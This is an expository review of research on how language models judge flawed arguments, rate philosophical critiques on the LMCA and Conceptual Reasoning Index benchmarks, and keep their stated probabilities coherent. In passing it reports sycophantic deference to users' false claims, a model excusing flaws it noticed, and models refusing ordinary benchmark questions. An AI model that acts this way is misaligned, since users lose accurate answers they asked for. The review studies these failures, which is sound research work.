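| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 94% | 79% | 94% |

The scores are cumulative, so even a small chance of giving way in each round can have a large effect on the final score. If GPT-4 had the same chance of giving way in each round on the first set, a final score of 71% would mean a chance of about 11% per round. None of these models is recent, and larger Llama models did better than smaller ones, so current models may give way less often.

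How well the models held up depended heavily on the type of fallacy. Equivocation, which uses a word in two senses, was the most effective against the Llama models. Llama 3.1 405B kept its right answer only 29% of the time against equivocation and 57% against a straw man, which misstates the opposing view. The vulnerability looks specific to a few fallacies. Shen and colleagues conclude that models are especially vulnerable to fallacies that distract or distort, but their table includes personal attacks and irrelevant diversions in that group, and Llama 3.1 405B resisted those about 90% of the time. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority, scoring 39% on the first set of questions and between 71% and 79% on the others.

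The result for equivocation is worrying for anyone who uses a model to examine an argument, since the argument about the secret promise can depend on two senses of "harm". But LoFa doesn't show that the double meaning persuaded the models. The arguments also contain facts that DeepSeek-R1 invented to support the false claim, and a model could change its answer because of those facts rather than the fallacy. A control with the same invented facts in a valid argument would show how much the fallacy adds to their effect.

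High scores on LoFa are ambiguous too, because every argument in it leads to a conclusion that the model has just shown it can recognise as false. Through the content effect, the model can reject the argument for that reason alone, without identifying the bad step. The same model might accept the same fallacy if the conclusion were true or unsettled.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance on the first set by 7 to 13 points for most fallacies, but lowered it by about 2 points for appeals to authority.

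Sycophancy is a related worry, but LoFa can't isolate it because the other party in the conversation always argues for the wrong answer. A model that defers to that party gets the same score as one that fails to see the fallacy. A tester could separate the two by presenting the same flawed argument as the user's own to some copies of a model and as a stranger's to others. In the closest result so far in mathematics, models in BrokenMath accepted more false theorems when the theorem appeared to be their own idea, which points away from simple deference.

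### Noticing a flaw and mentioning it

When a model's answer doesn't mention a flaw in a text, the model may have failed to detect it, or it may have detected it and answered the question anyway. Asking directly about flaws is likely to help in the second case but may do nothing in the first. Many experiments cannot distinguish these cases.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 openly available models on chains of made-up terms, such as "if A then B, if B then C" and so on up to F. The models were also told that A is true and C is false, and had to say whether F is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The premises conflict because A implies C, but a model has to take two steps to see this. Only "Indeterminate" counted as correct.

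The seven models that answer without a long chain of thought scored zero or almost zero, usually because they answered "True". They could handle the logic itself, since all seven followed consistent chains of 128 steps without error. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Some did better when the conflicting premise came last. A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 90% with the conflict at the end and 55% with it at the beginning, but two of the larger models did better with it at the beginning.

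Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. "True" is also defensible in that case, because contradictory premises can't all be true, so no counterexample is possible and any conclusion follows from them. A model could detect the conflict and still answer "True", and the three permitted answers give it no good way to report the conflict.

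*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) removed much of this ambiguity. It gave models conflicting statements about the positions of objects on a map and asked them either to infer how two objects were related or to point out that the statements were inconsistent. GPT-4o reported the inconsistency in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. A failure here is better evidence that a model did not notice, because the prompt invited it to speak up. (All the cases were inconsistent, so the test can't reveal false alarms.)

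Peer reviews are less certain evidence of what a system can find, because the reviewer decides what to include. Teo and colleagues could measure how much their systems leave out by also asking them directly about contradictions, without saying where to look. If a system reported a contradiction only when asked, its review understated what it could find, although the question might also have made it read more carefully.

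The best evidence on this point comes from the software definitions, because the models had to explain their verdicts and Ejaz and colleagues read samples of the explanations. In 62% of the sampled cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a falsified definition, its explanation discussed the problem but excused it. The figure for GPT-5.2 with reasoning was 22%. Opus's low detection rate therefore reflects both flaws it missed and flaws it excused, and a user would learn more from reading its explanations than from reading only its verdicts.

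Even a model's explanation can be hard to interpret. One falsified definition of "demand paging", a method of managing computer memory, left out where the pages of data go. Opus accepted the definition and explained that the pages are loaded into main memory, without identifying that detail as missing. It may have detected the gap and treated it as harmless, or processed the definition as though the words were there.

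## Judging objections to philosophical arguments

A grader can mark a model's work on a proof or a planted contradiction because someone knows the right answer. People don't agree on whether an act is wrong only if it harms someone, so a grader can't mark a model's verdict on that claim right or wrong. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if it has no accessible answer and no accepted method for settling it, but people can make progress on it by considering arguments. Most questions in ethics are conceptual, as are questions about free will and consciousness. Cooper and colleagues therefore test whether a model can tell good objections from bad ones.

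The assumption here is that people can agree on how good an objection is while disagreeing about the view it attacks, especially if they know exactly what the objection is replying to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Bob could bring up cases in which two acts have the same consequences but only one seems wrong. Or he could point out that the theory has trouble adding up infinite amounts of well-being. The second objection is harder to dispute but less central to utilitarianism. If Alice had said that she was discussing only finite cases, it would be almost irrelevant, and people on both sides of the debate over utilitarianism could accept that.

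### Positions, critiques and the rubric

The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset consists of positions, critiques that argue against them, and experts' ratings of the critiques. A position can be a single claim or a long essay. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Many of the positions come from books, blogs, magazines and students' coursework.

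The 2025 paper describes 951 critiques, about half of them written by language models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, use a larger version:

| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

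| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it is arguing? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does it concentrate on one issue? |
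| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the proportion by which a critique should lower the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. In one of the rubric's examples, a claim Z is true if either X or Y is true. Under the position, X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, which makes Z 75% likely. Refuting X would bring Z down to 50%, a drop of one third, so attacking X has a centrality of 1/3. If a critique only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6, so Z should fall by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

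To get the overall score, raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Appeals to authority count for nothing in the strength score, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 against a defence of dualism. A critique gets little credit for a point that anyone holding the position would obviously accept, such as that a policy could have unspecified downsides. Adding a false claim to a good critique lowers its correctness but usually doesn't change its strength.

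Under these rules, the case of the man who secretly reads a stranger's diary would score 1 for centrality as a critique of "an act is wrong only if it harms someone", because it attacks the whole claim. It would probably score somewhere in the middle for strength, because a defender has plausible replies.

### How far the experts agreed

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and five other people rated smaller numbers of them. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. The rating form hid where each critique came from, although the raters could often tell when a model had written one. When two raters gave widely different ratings, they discussed the critique and could add a revised rating, and the dataset kept the original.

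To measure agreement, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. The group then discussed the results for seven or eight hours. Cooper and colleagues asked the raters to change their ratings only in response to arguments. They measured the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted average that gives half its weight to the overall score and usually spreads the rest over the other dimensions. Before the discussion, the raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away.

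The comparison favours the human raters, because their ratings went into the final average. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other raters' ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were.

After discussion, the raters still disagreed widely about three of the 52 critiques. One of these responds to the position that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can make someone unfree. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall and the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78, mainly because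 they disagreed about how compelling the comparison is.

Another critique is that forced ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods violates people's right to choose where they live. Its ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether someone proposing such a policy would already have taken that right into account.

Raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments can make judgments much less subjective, but not entirely objective. They also acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Four of the six raters now work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and a more varied group might well have disagreed more.

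The larger version still relies mostly on Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques have only one rating. A model's score on LMCA therefore largely measures how closely it agrees with her. The cross-checks are decent evidence that her ratings are not idiosyncratic, at least by her colleagues' standards.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

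One position in LMCA concerns the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers hold that purely descriptive premises can't imply a conclusion about what someone ought to do. The position claims to have a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. According to the position, both premises are descriptive, since (1) is about what someone believes and (2) is about whether her beliefs are true. The conclusion is moral, so the argument appears to derive a moral claim from descriptive premises alone.

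According to one critique, the argument is valid but open to objection because premise (1) already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. The word "ought" appears in (1) only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks nobody has moral obligations can accept (1), just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

Another critique begins with the same concession and then attacks premise (2). The argument works only if (2) covers Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs, but (2) then implies that we ought to do whatever she believes we ought to do, which is a moral claim. So the person who denies all obligations can accept (1) but must then reject (2). The same three experts gave this critique 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

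All three experts gave both critiques a centrality of 1.00, because either one would defeat the position if it succeeded. The critiques' other ratings differ because only the attack on (2) succeeds. A philosopher might still dispute that attack, perhaps by insisting that (2) is only about Aunt Dahlia's reliability, so even the near-perfect ratings involve some judgment.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the attack on (1) at 0.9 overall, with 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. The attack fails because (1) describes a belief, and the "ought" is in the content of that belief. Opus 4's written reasoning included this point, but then Opus 4 wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through the belief and called this a well-known fallacy.

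A well-known fallacy of this kind is to slip a moral premise in among factual ones. Opus 4 seems to have matched the critique to that objection without checking whether the objection applied to this premise. Cooper and colleagues describe the mistake as one of Opus 4's largest on the dataset but fairly typical in kind, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that putting worked examples in the prompt prevented some of these failures.

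A user would get a report of a conflict that does not exist. A user who already doubted the argument could easily accept the explanation, because it names a real fallacy and quotes the right premise.

### Scoring a model's ranking

Cooper and colleagues score models mainly on whether they put critiques of the same position in the right order. For each pair, let *d* be the difference between the expert's two overall ratings. The model's error on the pair is

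0 if it prefers the same critique as the expert
*d* / 2 if it rates the two critiques equally
*d* if it prefers the other one

They average these errors over the pairs for each position, then average over positions. The result is the weighted ranking error.

Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The model reverses the top two, for a penalty of 0.4 (the gap between the expert's ratings), and puts the other two pairs in the right order. Its error is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 would add a penalty of only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert's preference is barely reliable when the ratings are that close.

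These are some of the 2025 scores, measured against Cooper's ratings on 856 pairs:

| Model | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

GPT-5's error was a little under half that of random ratings. The scores' margins of error are about 0.02, so the order of the top few models could be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues had wondered whether training models to please users or be cautious might make otherwise better models worse at questioning popular ideas. They found no sign of this, because newer and larger models generally did better.

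The ranking error does not measure how high the ratings are. Opus 4 gave the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.9, but it would lose nothing on that pair if it gave the good critique 0.95. Cooper and colleagues chose this measure partly because they wanted to test whether models could compare critiques, without rewarding them for guessing the typical rating. But someone who asks a model whether a single objection works has nothing to compare it with. Mean squared error does penalise ratings that are too high or too low, and by that measure only a few leading models beat a program that gives every critique the dataset's average rating, slightly over 0.3.

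### Whether more thinking helps

Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models with and without "thinking", meaning a long chain of thought. In some pairs they switched thinking on and off in the same model, and in others they compared a reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart. With thinking, the error fell in six pairs, rose in three and stayed the same in one. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. All the differences were small compared with the margins of error.

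Their best guess is that companies train this kind of thinking mainly on checkable problems in mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophical questions. This fits the much larger benefit that GPT-5-nano got from reasoning on syllogisms, but they did not test the guess. Another explanation is that the prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the versions without thinking wrote out some reasoning first. The experiment therefore shows that *extra* thinking added little for those models, but it did not test how they answer with no reasoning at all.

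*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up on the same dataset, includes a small test of models answering with and without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.0501 when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.0651 when it gave only a number. Alibaba's smaller Qwen 3.6-27B had errors of 0.0997 with reasoning and 0.1082 without. The paper reports no margins of error, so the results are only tentative evidence that written reasoning helps, perhaps more in the stronger model.

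### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other benchmarks into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, makes up 20%. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), makes up the remaining 20%.

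DTBench concerns situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose you and an exact copy of you must each decide, without communicating, whether to take $10 for yourself or have $100 sent to the other. Evidential decision theory recommends sending the $100, because that choice is strong evidence that your copy will do the same. Causal decision theory recommends taking the $10, because your choice can't affect what your copy does. Philosophers dispute which theory is right, but each gives a definite recommendation here.

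The index uses 407 questions with definite answers and leaves out another 130 about a model's attitudes, such as what it recommends in a disputed case. Random guessing would get 40% of the scored questions right, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. (When Fable 5 refused to answer a question in the index, Cooper and colleagues used Claude Opus 5's answer, so a few of the correct answers may not be its own.)

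The LMCA part of the index uses a different measure from the 2025 paper. According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A model whose ratings were all 0.2 too high would still score 100, because a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation. Converting GPT-5's ranking error of 0.080 into a score on this scale would require the underlying ratings.

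Human ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. The other two benchmarks have ceilings at or near 100, which gives the whole index an estimated ceiling of

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest total score as of 10 August 2026, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1 points. It ranked ahead of Fable 5, which does better on many other benchmarks. The total is weak evidence of how well Opus 5 judges objections, because its LMCA score could be as low as 56 if it got full marks on ACCoRD and DTBench.

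Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA score is still well below 85, while DTBench is nearly saturated. The leading models therefore work out what a theory implies in a strange case much more reliably than they match an expert's judgment of an objection. Some of the difference may come from the format, because choosing among given answers is easier than rating a critique on a continuous scale. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027.

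The index covers judging critiques but not writing them. To test writing, Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique and another rate it after seeing the experts' ratings of existing critiques of the same position. They describe the model's ratings as fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index.

### Style as a shortcut

Good and bad critiques in LMCA also differ in style. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while long critiques that the team wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well by detecting these differences without following the arguments.

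*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found the opposite tendency in Qwen 3.6-27B. Before any extra training, Qwen gave a rating of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. These percentages are rough because they come from 58 and 42 critiques, respectively. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the model-written critiques, because the team deliberately included some that model judges disagreed about or rated highly.

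After training on a few hundred expert ratings, Qwen rated none of the bad critiques 0.9 or higher. It might only have learned to give low ratings to text that sounds like a language model wrote it, so the researchers reworded the critiques and tested it again. The improvement remained and the ratings hardly changed. Wording is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the researchers point out that the model could still be relying on some superficial feature that rewording doesn't remove.

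In one of five data splits, longer training cut the ranking error on unseen critiques from 0.1106 to 0.0532. The researchers take the gains from training as evidence that models have more ability to judge arguments than ordinary prompts bring out. But training and testing both used the same experts' ratings, so some of the improvement may come from learning how strict those experts are. Testing the models against ratings from an unconnected group would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

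### Private data and Anthropic's role

LMCA is not public, and access is still by request. An early announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, offered about 500 of more than 1,000 critiques. The team said it couldn't assess requests properly, so it usually shared them only with applicants it already knew or could easily evaluate. Keeping the data private probably makes it harder for models to train on the answers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the ratings. The 2025 paper includes the full rubric and several rated examples, so readers can partly judge the standards.

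Published results can also come from different portions of the data. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used a version with 287 positions and 763 critiques and scored models by the weighted distance from the expert's ratings, so its results can't be compared with the index's. Epoch AI takes its figures from the index's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

Anthropic collaborated on the index, and its model ranks first. Joe Benton and Ethan Perez, two of the August 2026 post's six authors, work at Anthropic, and Perez also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The post discloses the collaboration but does not discuss the conflict of interest.

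The 2025 results are some evidence against a built-in preference for Anthropic's models, since OpenAI's GPT-5 came first on both of the paper's measures. The people who rated nearly all the critiques work at Redwood Research, not Anthropic. A subtler bias is still possible. Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest model judges, and if those judges included Claude models, some ratings may have moved towards Claude's opinions. When she rechecked most of her ratings of the 52 shared critiques, her impression, which she did not measure, was that seeing the models' judgments added little to the benefit of looking again.

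## Whether a model's own stated beliefs fit together

Expert ratings of objections are slow to collect, and other experts may dispute them. Testers can instead compare a model's answers to open questions with each other, which requires no ratings or correct answers. They ask logically related questions in separate sessions and check whether the answers can all be true. In a single session, the model would see its earlier answers and could make the later ones fit. Separate sessions are also closer to ordinary use, since people who ask related questions on different days rarely compare the replies.

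### What the answers must satisfy

In most of these tests, researchers ask the model for probabilities. Let A be the claim that a town council will close its library next year, B the claim that residents will protest, and C the claim that the council will cut library services.

| Constraint | Reason |
|---|---|
| P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | The library closes in every case where it closes and residents protest. |
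| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | The library either closes or doesn't. |
| P(A) ≤ P(C), if A implies C | Closing the library is one way of cutting services. |
| Anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers X to Z | Otherwise the preferences could run in a circle. |

The first three rules follow from probability theory, as long as every question draws on the same information. The fourth, transitivity, is more open to dispute, and some philosophers think rational preferences can be circular. But circular preferences can lose someone money. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X might pay a dollar to swap Z for Y, another to swap Y for X, and a third to swap X for Z. They would then have Z again, but three dollars less.

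### A bet the model must lose

Suppose a model gives the closure a probability of 0.30 in one session and "closure and protest" a probability of 0.40 in another. If these are its real odds, it should buy or sell tickets at those prices, where each ticket pays $1 if its claim comes true. A bettor could then buy a closure ticket from the model for $0.30 and sell it a "closure and protest" ticket for $0.40, leaving the model down $0.10 before either claim is settled.

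| Outcome | Model pays on A | Model collects on "A and B" | Model's final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure and protest | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Closure, no protest | $1 | $0 | −$1.10 |
| No closure | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

The model loses at least $0.10 whatever the council does. Bets that guarantee a loss like this are called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when the probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced them all.

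Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this theorem into a measure. If pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

incoherence = the largest guaranteed value of Σ bᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

In the library example, the two tickets have a total stake of $2, so the guaranteed profit is 0.05 per dollar staked. The smallest correction that removes the conflict is the same size, since it changes each answer by 0.05, moving both to 0.35.

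### ACCoRD

Nobody can verify whether fish are conscious, but a model's answers about it should still be consistent with each other. Cooper and colleagues built ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), part of their Conceptual Reasoning Index, to test this. For example, it asks one instance of a model for P(A) and another instance for P(A and B). Some items ask for preference orderings instead.

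Language models wrote the items, which contain close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. The team then reviewed and approved 567, and only those count towards the index. The human check matters because a faulty constraint makes good answers look inconsistent. If an item wrongly assumes that A implies B, a model can give A a higher probability than B without being inconsistent.

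A score of 100 means perfect consistency, and 0 means random guessing. In August 2026, even the best scores were well below 100, with every model at its maximum effort setting. Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain about when models will reach 100. GPT-4, the oldest model whose result they give a caveat for, refused to fully answer 18% of the items, so its score is based on incomplete data.

Claude Opus 5 ranks first on the overall index, but ACCoRD makes up only a fifth of the total, so the model may not be the most consistent.

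### Tests on forecasts

Betz and Richardson studied probabilistic coherence in 2023 using a controlled artificial language, according to *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026). Forecasts also let researchers compare consistency with accuracy, because the predicted events eventually happen or don't. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten constraints to forecasts by models of that time, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview. A forecaster failed the negation check if, for example, it gave a claim a probability of 0.5 and its denial 0.6.

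The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. For some constraints, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, though consistency on others was nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues then tried to use this connection by writing a program that adjusted a model's forecasts until they satisfied chosen constraints. The forecasts became more consistent on those constraints but not on others, and they didn't become more accurate.

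Andrews and Sarkar gave each of 15 models 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 events on the next day. In one set of answers, the probabilities for two adjoining ranges of returns were 0.40 and 0.38, but the probability for the two ranges combined was 0.82 instead of 0.78.

Average incoherence ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, any coherent set of probabilities would have differed from the Mistral model's answers by about 20 percentage points on at least one event. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked very similarly on accuracy and coherence (correlation 0.91).

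Incoherence also depended on the prompt. Irrelevant details could raise it tenfold. Naming the company raised it too, and adding a news headline raised it further, although a headline might be useful information. Incoherence fell when the prompt included a count of how often past returns had landed in each range.

### Noise or a stable conflict

Two sessions can disagree because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, give an example in which a model assigns a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, both to a claim and to its opposite. Each average is 0.5, so the averages add up to 1, as they should. But half the time, a single pair of answers adds up to 0.4 or 1.6. Averaging repeated answers removes this kind of conflict, but a user who asks each question once may still see it.

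In their own experiments, they found conflicts that averaging would not remove. They simulated networks of agents that state how likely a claim is after seeing their neighbours' estimates, then replaced the claim with its opposite and reversed all the numbers to match. Over 2,304 such cases, the paired answers of the small model Qwen3-4B added up to 1.18 on average instead of 1, so it tended to overrate whichever version it was shown. Qwen3-4B and two other small models from Meta and Google also gave inconsistent answers in simpler cases with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a red or a blue token. The conflicts were two to ten times larger than the changes caused by paraphrasing the claim, and they persisted under repeated sampling.

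Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated noise from stable conflict in seven much newer models. His test uses the law of total probability. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and puts the chance that the source is careful at 0.7. It also says that a new report is 0.9 likely to be true if the source is careful and 0.4 likely if it is careless. The report should then have a probability of

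0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

If the model gives 0.60 when asked directly, its answers conflict. Potash measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), so the gap here is −0.69. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

He asked some of the questions in three wordings. A gap that changes from one wording to the next is noise, and a gap that stays is a stable conflict. Averaging over three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, so he subtracted that:

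stable conflict² = average of (mean gap)² − noise² / 3

| Model | Average gap, one wording | Noise | Stable conflict (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
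| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but the estimate of stable conflict is much higher for Gemini, so asking several times should help more with GLM. But the intervals overlap and are too wide to rank most of the models, so the estimate of zero for Opus doesn't show that it is more consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek was almost perfectly consistent on most items and far off on a few.

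When the prompt stated every probability, the models had almost no trouble with the simpler kinds of question. The largest gaps came from claims with several linked parts where the evidence was described only in phrases such as "most sources are careful", and they averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. These questions are closer to what people ask about real arguments. But DeepSeek still had a stable conflict of 0.36 over all the items that stated every probability, which was larger than on the items described in words.

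Longer reasoning was not associated with better consistency. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. This comparison is weak evidence because the models ran at different effort settings. But Potash also found no connection between reasoning length and consistency within a model when rewording a question made its reasoning longer or shorter.

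### Larger models and implication

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 base models satisfy constraints on which words are acceptable. For example, if "dog" is an acceptable way to complete "A golden retriever is a …", then "mammal" should be too. The study estimated how acceptable a word was from the model's next-word probability, without asking the model to state a probability. The transitivity items used two premises, such as that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal. Bigger models did worse on some constraints.

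These are the shares of items on which the smallest and largest model in each family satisfied the constraint better than chance:

| Family | One premise: smallest → largest | Two premises: smallest → largest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million to 12 billion parameters) | 80% → 45% | 81% → 40% |
| Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion) | 69% → 50% | 53% → 35% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion) | 83% → 64% | 76% → 56% |

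Richardson and colleagues' explanation is that larger models spread probability differently over related statements. The smallest Gemma model gave the broader word ("mammal") a higher probability than the specific one ("dog") on 65% of items, compared with 30% for the largest. The researchers warn against concluding that larger models reason worse overall, because a change that reduces consistency on one constraint could improve other things.

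The warning is right, and the scoring gives a further reason for it. The study treats the two predictions as independent, so the score for a one-premise item is

1 − P(dog) × (1 − P(mammal))

and the model passes if this is above 0.75. A model that knows nothing about golden retrievers and gives both words 0.1 scores 0.91 and passes. A better-informed model that gives "dog" 0.9 and "mammal" 0.6 scores 0.64 and fails. It has broken the rule, but it has also learned two facts that the first model lacks. "Dog" is also simply the more natural word to write next. None of this tells us what a current assistant would answer if someone asked it whether golden retrievers are mammals.

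### Reversing the inference

An implication usually runs one way. "A black dog" implies "a dog", but not the reverse. In *Assessing Logical Coherence of LLMs via Fine-Grained NLI*, Larraya, Altuna and colleagues (2026) asked models how pairs of short phrases were related, then reversed the direction and checked whether the two answers were consistent. They often weren't, which the researchers attribute to shallow pattern matching. Chan and colleagues found that base models mistakenly treat an implication as if it ran both ways.

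Larraya and colleagues use two versions of the score, "soft" and "hard", to separate consistency from correctness. The distinction is necessary because a model could give two answers that are compatible but both wrong, for example that "a dog" implies "a black dog" and that the reverse doesn't hold.

They conclude that current transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, lack this kind of coherence. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because it only shows how particular models behaved, and another model with the same design might pass.

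### Writing something and then judging it

A model can also use a concept inconsistently. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a certain property and then, in a second call, to judge whether it had that property. The tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. This resembles the comparison behind the Epistemic Stability Index, but uses ordinary prose instead of formal proofs.

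In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve the new question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is within the margin of error of chance. A low score could mean that the model rewrote the question badly, or that it rewrote it well but couldn't solve it.

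In another test, models had to give a right answer supported by a bad reason, and then assess the reasoning. The average score was 0.58, but GPT-5 scored about zero. This matters to anyone who asks a model to check an explanation it has just written. By contrast, when models had to give an example of a concept and then say whether it was one, their answers nearly always agreed (0.89).

### Finding the wrong answer

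When two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, provided the claims meant the same thing in both sessions, but the conflict doesn't show which. Potash could check which answer was closer to the truth because he had built his questions with known probabilities. When Gemini's answers conflicted badly, its direct answer was usually further from the truth than the one calculated from its other answers. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was closer on average.

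Joy found an even sharper contrast between Jev and Laya, two systems that sort text into categories and give a probability for each. He tested each system both choosing a specific category directly and working through broad categories first. On one set of user requests, working through the broad categories lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. So if a user gets one answer by asking a whole question and a different one by asking about its parts, they have no general reason to prefer either.

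The size of a conflict is still a useful warning of error. In all seven models Potash tested, larger gaps between answers went with larger errors in the direct answer, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that part of this is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

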